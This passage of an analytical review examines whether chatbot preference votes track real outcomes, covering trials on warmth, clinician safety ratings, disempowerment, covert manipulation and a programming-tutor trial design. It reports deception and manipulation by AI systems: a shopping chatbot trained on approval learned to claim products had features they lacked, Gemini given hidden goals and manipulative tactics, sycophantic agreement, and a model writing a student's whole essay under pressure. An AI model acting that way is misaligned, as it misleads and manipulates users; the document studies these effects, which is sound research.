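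Approval therefore rose with use, whereas the appeal of the warmer chatbots fell in Kirk and colleagues' trial. The trials measured different things with different models, and five days may be too short for the novelty to wear off. First impressions of a chatbot are not always too favorable. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial initially overrated the warm chatbots but underrated the cool ones.

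Akbulut and colleagues also asked participants before and after the week how comfortable they would be asking various advisers for help. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than an acquaintance, a friend or an expert. Two of the three groups had also become less comfortable asking people. One had used a chatbot with no personal information, and the other had used one that remembered their earlier conversations.

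In the third group, the chatbot drew on a questionnaire people had filled in beforehand, and their comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The researchers suggest that a chatbot working from a file of personal facts seems more like a machine and so less like a substitute for a friend. If that is right, a developer can change how a chatbot affects people's willingness to turn to one another without making it less useful, because ratings of usefulness rose equally in all three groups. But the difference between the groups was clear for experts and only borderline for friends, and it was one of many comparisons.

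Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the decline in comfort with human advisers might have come from something other than chatbot use, such as answering the same questions twice in a week. The researchers also did not check whether anyone stopped confiding in friends. They found no effect of personalisation on participants' confidence in handling their own lives, or on how many impossible suggestions participants accepted from the chatbot in a final task.

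The finding fits with longer-term work on sycophancy. Akbulut and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ibrahim and colleagues in which repeated exposure to sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their interactions with other people. The conflict experiments found damage to one relationship, but this effect might extend to others, since someone used to constant agreement might find all their friends a little disappointing by comparison. Lower satisfaction harms the person who feels it, but it doesn't establish that the friendships themselves have got worse.

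In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, by text or with one of two voices, for personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. People who spent more time with it each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and to socialise less with other people.

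The researchers assigned the voice and the type of conversation at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Lonely people may have talked longer, so the link between heavy use and loneliness doesn't show that the chatbot made anyone lonely. Even so, a company that took long daily sessions as a sign of satisfaction would have counted many of its loneliest users among its most satisfied.

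### The case that chatbots help

None of these trials randomly assigned anyone to go without a chatbot, so they can't rule out that chatting with one is good for people. Kirk and colleagues note that other studies have reported that AI companions improve mood and reduce loneliness and even suicidal thoughts. A warm chatbot and a cool one could be equally helpful to someone who would otherwise have spoken to nobody that day, and comparing the two would not reveal that benefit.

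Most people in these trials were also doing reasonably well, and someone with a busy social life has little loneliness for a chatbot to relieve. A recently widowed man who can't sleep might benefit far more from having a chatbot to talk to at night, but he might also be more at risk of becoming dependent on it. Average results from the general population provide little evidence about either effect in people like him.

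Both British teams limit their conclusions to general-purpose chatbots. Products built for mental health can follow a course of treatment, set exercises between sessions and refer people to a human, and researchers have tested many of them for depression and anxiety. Luettgau and colleagues say these tests have not yet produced a consensus about long-term effects. A good result for one of these products would not show that an ordinary chatbot with a high win rate helps people, because the product uses a therapeutic method that was not chosen through preference votes.

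In Luettgau and colleagues' data, people who followed the chatbot's advice improved more than those who didn't, which is somewhat encouraging for developers. But the same was true of suggestions about hobbies, and motivated people may both follow advice and feel better for other reasons, so this doesn't show that the chatbot caused the improvement. About 6% to 8% of people in each group got noticeably worse on measures of depression or anxiety, at similar rates whether they had discussed a problem or a hobby.

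A developer who chose between Kirk and colleagues' warm and cool chatbots by a vote on the first conversation would have picked the warm one. Users would have found the conversations more pleasant, though they would have enjoyed them less each week, and they would not have benefited in any other way.

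## Checking whether preferred answers are safer

Asking ordinary users to vote on safety doesn't work well, since most of HUMAINE's comparisons on trust, ethics and safety ended in ties. Doctors judging medical answers should do better because they can recognize dangerous answers.

*Preferred, Not Safer*, by researchers at the Swiss university EPFL, is the most direct test of whether pairwise votes favour safer answers. More than 736 clinicians compared answers from 13 language models to patient cases and medical questions, casting 26,804 votes without knowing which model wrote each answer. They also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several qualities, including harmlessness (recommending nothing dangerous) and accuracy (getting the facts right and following current guidelines). The researchers counted a score of −1 or −2 as a failure, meaning that the answer could at least mislead someone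 or left out something important.

### What the clinicians' votes show

The researchers checked whether the answer a clinician preferred also received higher safety scores from that clinician. They could do this for the 5,168 comparisons with complete scores, about a fifth of all the votes. The preferred answer scored higher on harmlessness in 54.0% of these comparisons, the same in 42.0%, and lower in 4.0%. For accuracy, the figures were 61.0%, 36.9% and 2.1%.

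| Preferred answer's score, compared with the other answer's | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

These results are much more favorable to pairwise preference than the paper's title suggests. When a clinician gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, the preferred answer was safer 93% of the time. When the accuracy scores differed, it was more accurate 97% of the time.

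The paper puts more weight on the 46.0%, describing these votes as carrying no positive safety signal. But if two answers are equally safe, a clinician has to choose between them on other grounds. A tie is worrying when both answers are dangerous, and the paper's figures don't separate those ties from ties between two safe answers.

The 93% is probably too high, however, because the same person voted and gave the scores. A clinician who liked an answer may have scored it generously on everything. Having one clinician vote and another score the answers would be a stronger test. The match would probably be weaker, especially for accuracy, where the clinicians agreed with one another less than on harmlessness.

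### Why the ranking of models looks worse

The paper's main argument is based on the models' overall results, shown in the next table. It lists each model's Bradley–Terry score, on a scale where a lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and the share of its harmlessness scores that were failures. The last column shows which models also had to interpret images of electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity.

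| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | ECG images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | No |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | No |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | Yes |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | Yes |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | No |
| Qwen-VL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | Yes |
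| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | No |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | No |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | Yes |

Across these 12 models, the correlation between preference score and failure rate is about −0.06, close to zero, and the rank correlation is also −0.06. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.6 to 0.5. The paper's chart of preference against harmlessness failures, however, gives a correlation of −0.61 and a rank correlation of −0.64. The table leaves out one of the 13 models, but adding it at any rank could not change the table's rank correlation to −0.64.

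Even the direction of the −0.61 correlation is unclear. If the researchers correlated failures with preference scores, preferred models failed less often, which is the opposite of their claim. If they used rank numbers, with 1 for the favourite, preferred models failed more often.

A correlation between models would be hard to interpret because the models answered different questions. Medical specialties chose models that suited their work, and only some models were given images. The five models that read ECGs had the five highest rates of accuracy failure, from 26% to 42%. Among the other seven, the correlation between preference and harmlessness failures is about +0.22, so its sign depends on which models are included.

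Differences in the questions models received can also explain how votes could favour safer answers while the ranking did not favour safer models. Suppose clinicians prefer the better answer in every comparison. A model that is mostly asked to read ECGs, and reads them badly, will have a high failure rate but also a high preference score if its opponents read them even worse. Another model might have a low failure rate because it answers easy questions safely, but a low preference score because its opponents' answers are slightly better.

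The paper's conclusion contrasts the most preferred model, GPT-OSS, which had an 18.0% failure rate, with a "more conservative model", Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 7.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second most preferred model in the study, and the preference scores predict that GPT-OSS would win only 52% of votes between the two. If the two models had similar cases, this is a good example of votes failing to reveal a large difference in safety, but it doesn't show that clinicians strongly favoured the more dangerous model.

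Some of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. For example, it reports harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones, but no model in its main table failed more than 18% of the time.

The ECG results support the paper's warning better than its correlations do. Clinicians marked 89.9% of the ECG answers as failing on harmlessness or accuracy. If they had compared two ECG answers picked at random, both would have failed at least 80% of the time. Voting would still produce a winner for each pair and a top-ranked model on a leaderboard. The models that read the ECGs are old by now, but the same problem would arise with any task that all the compared models do badly.

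### Are clarity and completeness superficial?

*Preferred, Not Safer* also claims that "surface" features explain slightly more of the votes than safety does. The researchers predicted the votes from two sets of features. The safety set was the clinicians' scores for harmlessness and accuracy, and the surface set was the answer's length and the clinicians' scores for clarity and completeness.

They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than a coin toss and 1 for perfect prediction. The safety model scored 0.551, the surface-feature model 0.588 and the model with all the features 0.731. This means the safety model gave the clinician's actual choice a probability of about 73% on average (geometric mean), the surface-feature model 75% and the full model 83%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

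A lead of two percentage points is small, given that the leading set has an extra feature. The sets also explain many of the same votes, since their separate values add up to 1.14 but the full model reaches only 0.731. In medicine, completeness is often part of safety. An answer about headaches that leaves out the signs of a bleed is dangerous because it is incomplete. Clarity also affects safety if a patient could misread a dose.

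Length is the only plainly superficial feature of the three, and the paper doesn't report how well it predicts votes by itself, though preferred answers tended to be longer. Among shorter answers, models with higher accuracy scores also tended to be more popular, with a rank correlation of 0.62, but among longer answers the correlation was only 0.01. Perhaps errors are harder to spot in a long answer, but longer answers also failed about twice as often, so they may have dealt with harder cases.

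### A ranking adjusted for safety

One proposed ranking combines votes with safety scores. If a clinician prefers answer A but scores B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, the vote counts for B instead. Refitting the Bradley–Terry model to the changed votes moves some of the more cautious models up the ranking and some persuasive but less safe ones down.

Using this method to show that the new ranking is safer would be circular, because changing votes to match the safety scores makes the ranking agree better with those scores, whether or not they are right. A real test would need a separate measure, such as scores from other clinicians on new cases.

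The rule also has trouble when the two safety scores disagree, because it reverses the clinician's choice whichever answer they prefer. Suppose A is more accurate and B is more harmless. The rule changes a vote for A to B because B is more harmless, and it changes a vote for B to A because A is more accurate.

The adjustment also doesn't account for how dangerous an answer is. It treats a vote for a +1 answer over a +2 answer the same as a vote for a −2 answer over a +2 answer. If both answers score −2 on harmlessness and accuracy, the original vote stands and one dangerous answer counts as a win. At most about 6% of the fully scored votes met the conditions for a change, so any large moves in the ranking probably involved models with close scores or contradictions concentrated in a few models. The paper also recommends publishing each model's failure rate beside its preference score, which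 avoids these problems.

Neither ranking measures what happens to patients, because the clinicians scored answers that nobody had acted on. A doctor can recognise a dangerous dose in an answer but can't tell from the answer whether a patient would take it, or whether the patient had left out an important symptom. Many people in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots left out important symptoms.

### Conversations that could lead users astray

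Harm is harder to define in personal conversations, where there are no clinical guidelines to check an answer against. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations between people and Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked for Anthropic at the time. The paper defines disempowerment as having false beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's own values.

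Transcripts rarely show a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation could lead to one of these results. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister kept returning to a chatbot, it might assure her that her sister was a narcissist, which could distort her beliefs. It might also decide for her whether her sister deserved forgiveness, or write every message she sent. The researchers reserved the label "severe" for cases such as a chatbot confirming a delusion or a user handing over many decisions in different parts of life, so drafting one message would not count.

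Another Claude model rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, though that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe ratings were most common for potential to distort beliefs, at 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe ratings in each of the other two categories were rarer, but occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000.

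About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an evaluator who tested a typical mix would see relatively few risky conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then checked whether users approved of such conversations, using a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average. This was true for all three kinds of disempowerment, and the pattern was similar across subjects.

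When the transcript contained signs that harm had actually occurred, approval depended on the kind of harm. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs still had above-average approval. But approval was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or accepted judgements that weren't their own. For example, some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back and said they regretted it.

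This is partly because people can't object to a false belief while they still hold it. The low approval in the other cases is less informative than it looks, because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's regret, and a user who had just complained about the result was unlikely to press thumbs-up. Someone who sent a message Claude had drafted, lost a friend and never mentioned it to Claude would not be counted as harmed.

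These ratings come from people who chose to give them, and those people may differ from other users. People who are very attached to a chatbot might approve of almost anything it writes. Thumbs-up ratings are also not pairwise votes, so the study doesn't show that the same people would reject a more careful reply if they could compare the two.

### What a reward model chose

Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment that did compare responses to the same message, although a reward model, not a person, chose between them. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers created 360 conversations designed to provoke disempowering responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 responses to each. They then used the reward model to select the highest-scoring one from increasingly large sets of these responses.

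As the reward model was given more responses to choose from, it should have picked disempowering ones more often if it favoured them and less often if it avoided them. The rate changed little. By comparison, if half of all responses were disempowering, a judge that avoided them whenever it could would pick one only about 0.4% of the time when choosing from eight.

The experiment is better evidence that the reward model is indifferent to disempowering responses than that it favours them. The paper says that the model "sometimes prefers" these responses, but choosing at random would also sometimes select them. Indifference would still be a problem for developers, because training against an indifferent reward model would not remove the behaviour. However, the prompts were artificial, and the model that labelled the responses sometimes gave different labels to responses with no apparent difference,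 which could have hidden a weak preference for or against disempowering responses.

### Whether people notice manipulation

If users noticed a chatbot manipulating them and marked it down, their votes could protect them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings that help to test this. In this Google DeepMind study, which is separate from the five-day trial of personal advice, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two invented health supplements.

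About a third of the participants read cards with one-sided arguments. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to push them towards a particular option. One version was also told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and fear, while the other was told not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Afterwards, the people who had talked to a chatbot rated their agreement with statements about it from 1 to 5. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the version with only a hidden goal and the second is for the version told to manipulate.

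| What people rated | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 4.25 / 4.24 | 3.90 / 4.06 | 2.71 / 3.16 |
| Enjoyable | 4.08 / 4.09 | 3.81 / 3.97 | 2.90 / 3.21 |
| Balanced and objective | 3.70 / 3.50 | 3.56 / 3.47 | 2.48 / 2.64 |
| Mainly trying to help the user decide well | 3.64 / 3.50 | 3.80 / 3.82 | 2.73 / 2.99 |

In the policy conversations, a language model flagged a manipulative tactic in 30.3% of responses from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of those from the other version. People rated the more manipulative version as less balanced (effect size −0.16) and less concerned with helping them decide well (−0.11), but just as helpful and enjoyable.

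If people cast pairwise votes in line with these ratings, they would split evenly on which chatbot was more helpful, and only about 55% would choose the less manipulative version as more balanced.

Both versions secretly argued for one side, yet their average ratings for balance in the policy and finance conversations were above the midpoint of the scale. People in the conflict experiments also had trouble recognising that a chatbot was taking their side.

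In the finance and health conversations, people rated the version told to manipulate as more helpful. The gap was largest for health, with an effect size of 0.31. If votes followed the ratings, that version would get about 59% of them. In the health conversations, it also changed the minds of 55% of people who initially leaned towards the supplement it wasn't promoting, compared with 41% for the version with only a hidden goal. The researchers had chosen at random which supplement the chatbot would promote, so people were rewarding influence that was unrelated to which one suited them.

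That doesn't show that people liked being manipulated. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows how much the two versions differed in the health conversations. They suggest that safety guardrails may have made the chatbot stick closely to its instructions on health. Users found the version with only a hidden goal more repetitive, which may be why they preferred the other one.

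More manipulation didn't always mean more influence. In the policy conversations, where the model argued for an arbitrary position, about 49% of people who initially disagreed changed their minds after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 46% for the other version and 31% for the cards. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance. Appeals to guilt and fear went with fewer changes of mind, perhaps because people resist tactics they recognise. The less manipulative version was nearly as persuasive on policy, and people had less reason to be suspicious of it.

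Each of these approval ratings is for a single chatbot, and every chatbot in the study had a hidden goal, so the study can't show whether people would spot a one-sided argument if they saw it next to an honest answer.

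## Designing an evaluation that measures preference and outcomes together

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that teaches people to program. Version A, which customers use now, mostly gives hints. Version B writes more of the code, and the company expects people to prefer it. Before replacing A, the company wants to know whether beginners who practise with B end up worse at programming on their own. One evaluation can measure both which version people prefer and how well they program without it, but the company has to plan for that from the start.

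### Planning the trial

The company should first write down the decision, which here is whether to replace A with B for beginners in January. A company deciding whether to advertise that its chatbot teaches people to program would need a different comparison.

Next the company chooses one main outcome, such as users' scores on a programming test taken without AI, a month after they finish four weeks of practice with the chatbot. If it compared two identical chatbots on 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The company can record other outcomes, but it shouldn't base the decision on whichever looks best.

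It also has to name a harm that would stop the release no matter how popular B is. For example, it might accept a skill loss of up to 0.10 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. It must set this limit before seeing any results, because afterwards almost any loss can seem small enough to accept. Rare, severe harms need separate tests. Even if B did serious harm to none of 1,570 people in a trial, the true rate could still be as high as one in 500.

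For the January decision, comparing A with B is enough. But if the company wants to claim that either version helps people, it needs a third group without a chatbot. In the Turkish school trial, pupils who used GPT Tutor did better in the exam than those who used GPT Base, but no better than those who had books instead of a chatbot.

It is difficult to keep a control group from using chatbots. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, points out that participants can use commercial chatbots after hours and that search engines now include AI. If a fifth of the control group used an equally effective chatbot, the measured benefit would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 56% more people to detect it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that people who know they were not given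 the chatbot may stop trying, which exaggerates its benefit, or try harder, which hides it. It may be more realistic to let the control group use whatever they normally would and record what they use.

The company should then assign each learner to version A or B at random and keep them on it. Randomising each reply would work for collecting votes, but after a month every learner would have had much the same mixture of A and B, so their test scores couldn't show which was better. If learners share their work, as pupils in a class do, the company should randomise whole classes.

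The analysis should compare everyone assigned to A with everyone assigned to B, including people who hardly used the chatbot. Comparing heavy users with light ones would repeat the problem in the four-week ChatGPT trial by MIT and OpenAI, where people chose how much to use the chatbot. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), an updated report on that trial found no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

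People who spend a month with one version can't compare it with the other, so the votes have to be collected separately. The company can randomly set aside some of its recruits to try both versions without knowing which is which. It can also let the trial's participants try the other version after their last test and then vote, which would show whether a month's experience changes people's preferences. The four-week trial of warmer and cooler chatbots is a good model for the rest of the design because it tracked participants' ratings and wellbeing.

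Everyone takes a skill test before the first session, another when the four weeks end and a third one month later. The first test makes it possible to adjust for starting ability, and the last shows whether any difference persists.

Before anyone looks at the results, the company should publicly register its analysis, including the main outcome, the permitted loss and how it will treat missing scores. If it skipped the skill tests and relied on votes, its trial would have a surrogate as the main outcome. Medicine has a checklist for reporting such trials, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*.

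The company should report the win rate and the difference in skill separately, each with its own interval. A combined score would let a higher win rate offset a loss of skill, using a weighting that customers never agreed to. Like the safety-adjusted medical ranking, it could also hide how serious a problem was.

### How many people it takes

Evaluators usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power, which means that they would detect a difference of a given size 80% of the time. Suppose raters really prefer B 55% of the time. The number of independent votes needed to distinguish that from 50% is:

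(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45))² / 0.05² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The 0.5 and the square root are the standard deviations of a single vote when the true win rate is 50% and 55%, respectively.

If each person casts ten votes, those votes will be somewhat alike. With a correlation of 0.1 between votes from the same person, the company needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many votes, or about 1,490, but only 149 people to cast them.

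For an outcome such as a skill test, the number of people per group depends on the effect size, *d*:

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

| Difference to detect | People needed in total |
|---|---|
| 55% win rate, one vote each | 780 |
| 55% win rate, ten votes each | 149 |
| Effect size of 0.3 | 350 (175 per group) |
| Effect size of 0.1 | 3,140 (1,570 per group) |

A third group without a chatbot would raise the last figure to 4,710.

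The difference in time is larger still. At five minutes a vote, 149 people could cast all their votes in a combined total of about 125 hours, and the company could have the results the same day. If 3,140 people practised for ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, that would take more than 10,000 hours in total, and the final scores would arrive two months after they started. Evaluators of biological risk have a similar problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) estimates that ethical review, experiments and interpretation could take weeks to months, which makes such trials impractical for every new release.

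A single preference vote isn't much more informative than a single test score. If ratings follow a bell curve, a 55% win rate corresponds to an effect size of about 0.18, and detecting an effect of that size between two groups would take about 1,000 people. Preference is easier to measure mainly because each rater can vote many times in an hour. Differences in preference may also be larger than differences in outcome, as they were in the warmth trial.

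The company can recruit fewer people by adjusting for scores on the first skill test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the last test, the adjustment removes about half the variance, so each group needs about 800 people instead of 1,570.

### Drop-out, model changes and suspected harm

Users who drop out can bias the result, especially if more of them leave one version than the other. Suppose a fifth of B's users never take the final test and would have scored 0.25 standard deviations lower than B's other users. Leaving them out makes B's average look 0.05 standard deviations higher than it is, which is half the permitted loss. The company should invite everyone to the final test, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and pay them for taking it. It should also report how much lower the missing users would have to score to change the decision.

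The chatbot may also change during the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes suppliers that update a model halfway through a study without telling anyone. The company should fix both versions if it can. If it can't, it should run the groups at the same time and log every update, so that both versions at least change on the same dates. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that a trial of a product that keeps changing measures the effect of a sequence of versions. That may be what the company wants to know if it plans to keep updating B, but the result won't describe the version it finally releases.

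Random assignment is harder to justify when researchers expect one of the chatbots to harm people. A small, temporary loss of programming skill may be an acceptable risk if people knowingly agree to it and get free lessons afterwards, but it would not be acceptable to assign people with delusions to a chatbot that encourages those delusions. When a suspect chatbot is already in use, researchers can often randomly give some of its users a safer version, which tests the same difference while reducing the harm. An independent group should check the results during the trial and stop it if the harm passes a limit set beforehand.

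Skipping the trial isn't necessarily safer. If the company releases B anyway, it exposes all its customers to the suspected harm without asking them or measuring the result.

### Testing whether votes predict outcomes

The company can't run a two-month trial for every update, so it wants to know when votes alone are enough. It can check whether votes are related to outcomes within individual people, between the groups in one trial, or across many pairs of systems.

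To test whether learners' votes predict which version teaches them more, the company lets them try both versions and vote, then assigns each learner one at random, as Balepur and colleagues did with plans. If learners who get the version they voted for learn more than those who don't, learners can tell to some extent which version suits them, and the company might offer both. But this result doesn't show which version to choose if the company can offer only one.

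Comparing the randomised groups shows whether the version that wins more votes also produces better outcome scores. The two don't always match. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), Mozannar, Chen and colleagues had 243 people program with help from seven language models. Models with better scores on standard coding tests made programmers more productive, though by less than expected from those scores. Programmers' preferences did not correlate with their performance. The study inferred preference from behaviour such as accepting a model's suggestions, not from blind pairwise votes.

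The strongest test is to measure both *p*, the share of votes, and Δ, the difference in outcome, for many pairs of systems, because one trial gives only one comparison. The company's next decision will be about a new pair, so it needs to know how well votes have predicted outcomes for earlier pairs. Similarly, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which medical treatments to fund give most weight to evidence that a treatment's effect on the surrogate tracks its effect on the outcome across trials. They give less weight to evidence that the surrogate and the outcome are correlated in individual patients, and least to a plausible biological mechanism.

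Measuring outcomes for many systems is feasible. *StudentBench* (2026) tested 13 AI tutors with 2,383 people preparing for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate study, and measured how much their scores rose. If researchers also collected preference votes on these tutors, they could check whether the more popular ones produced larger gains. With only 13 systems, however, an observed correlation of 0.5 between votes and gains would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.8.

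Another problem arises when the same people supply both measures. Suppose that by chance one group in a trial has more cheerful people than the other. That group will probably rate its chatbot higher and also report better wellbeing. Over many small trials, ratings will seem to predict wellbeing even if none of the chatbots affects either. Sigerson and colleagues describe a remedy called experiment splitting. The researcher randomly divides each trial in two and takes the preference result from one half and the outcome from the other, so the chance differences in the two results are unrelated.

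The best quick measure also depends on the size of the trial. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, define the quality of a quick measure as the correlation between its observed result and the true effect on the later outcome:

quality = true correlation / √(1 + noise / signal)

The true correlation is the correlation between the real effects on the quick measure and those on the later outcome. Signal is the variance of the real effects on the quick measure across experiments, and noise is the variance of the error in a single experiment.

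Suppose votes have a true correlation of 0.5 with later skill and a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25, while a test the next day has a true correlation of 0.9 but a ratio of 8. The quality is then 0.45 for votes and 0.30 for the test, so votes are the better guide. With ten times as many people, both ratios fall tenfold. The quality of votes rises only to 0.49, but that of the test rises to 0.67. Tripuraneni and colleagues applied their method to 307 experiments on a recommendation system. The method assumes that new experiments resemble past ones, which is doubtful when a company changes what its chatbot is designed to do.

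Experience from online platforms gives some support for quick measures. Sigerson and colleagues report on a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom thought that short-term and long-term effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 Netflix experiments, decisions based on two weeks of data matched those based on two months 95% of the time. But these platforms mostly wanted to predict business outcomes such as return visits, and their quick measure was often an early reading of the same outcome, whereas a preference vote measures something different from a skill test.

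The exceptions were also concentrated in a few areas, including changes to the quality of content. For some of its users, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and pages built to display adverts. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years. Flattery in a chatbot may work more like clickbait than like an ordinary design change. The experts also warned against applying a surrogate learned from one kind of experiment to another kind. Votes that predicted learning for earlier versions might therefore not predict it for A and B, which differ in how much of the work they leave to the learner.

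### Asking again after the result

If a trial is too expensive, the company could ask customers for another rating a month later. By then some will have tried to write a program alone. But they won't know how much they would have learned from the other version. They may also give the chatbot too much credit, as people who followed a chatbot's advice may have done in Luettgau and colleagues' trial.

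Another approach is to show raters a likely outcome before they judge. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this approach, called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), to train chatbots that advised shoppers. The chatbot could see the details of three products, but the shopper, played by a language model, could not. The shopper asked questions, then bought one product or none.

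In ordinary training, a language model chose the better of two shopping conversations without knowing what happened afterwards. In hindsight training, it was first told the outcome, for example that the television the shopper bought lacked the required 8K resolution. Both methods therefore used pairwise preferences from a model rather than from people. Liang and colleagues scored the purchases separately, giving −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

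As ordinary training went on, the simulated shoppers' satisfaction rose while their purchases got worse. The chatbot had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Hindsight training improved both satisfaction and purchases.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other to shop for an item with a required feature. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 after choosing. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the item.

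| Result | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after choosing | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

If people had voted in line with their first ratings, the vote would have split close to 50–50 between the two chatbots, although purchase scores differed by an effect size of about 0.8. First ratings had no detectable correlation with purchase scores among users of the chatbot trained on immediate judgements, but they did correlate among users of the other chatbot. This fits the earlier model in which training on approval weakens the connection between approval and benefit.

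Hindsight worked well here partly because the researchers knew which products met the requirement. For the woman who quarrelled with her sister, a simulator would have to guess how the sister would react. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't give the chatbot a reason to deceive people, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed. They are right, but a simulator that wrongly assumed that sisters respond well to angry messages would still reward the chatbot for drafting them. The shoppers in the human study also had no money at stake and received answers prepared in advance.

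### Rubrics and simulated users

Experts can score a reply against a rubric, which lists what a good reply should do. This is much cheaper than a trial, and a teacher may notice that version B gives the answer away even if a learner misses this. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) notes that most current research on AI tutors evaluates their responses instead of what students learn. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that AI tutors can improve learning, but that high scores for teaching quality are not enough to show that they do.

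Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers* (2026) describes a chatbot specially trained to support young people who look after relatives. The chatbot scored highest on two measures of similarity to reference answers, and a language-model judge preferred it to the original model. Yet 90 young people, half using each version, rated the two similarly overall. The groups were too small to detect anything but a large difference, and the group using the original model included more caregivers. The study also measured users' opinions, not whether either version helped them cope.

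Language models can act as both users and judges. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that simulated users with detailed profiles rated assistants much as people did, with a rank correlation of about 0.7 for both maths tutoring and writing documents. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online shopping tasks. The simulations, however, underestimated AI agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. To predict B's effect on skill as well as its approval ratings, a simulated user would have to learn and forget as beginners do.

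### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026), by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, attempts to measure effects on users without a trial. It tests ten models on 809 behaviours drawn from 26 sets of tests. One language model simulates a teenage or adult user for up to six turns, often pressing the chatbot to misbehave. Another then judges whether the chatbot showed the behaviour.

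A chatbot passes a test if it shows a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to reason for themselves, or avoids a harmful one, such as doing a student's work without teaching anything. Across 48,540 conversations, the chatbots passed 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviour and 53.1% of those for harmful behaviour.

Learning had the worst results of the 14 subject areas. Models showed the desirable behaviour 45.9% of the time and avoided the harmful one 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

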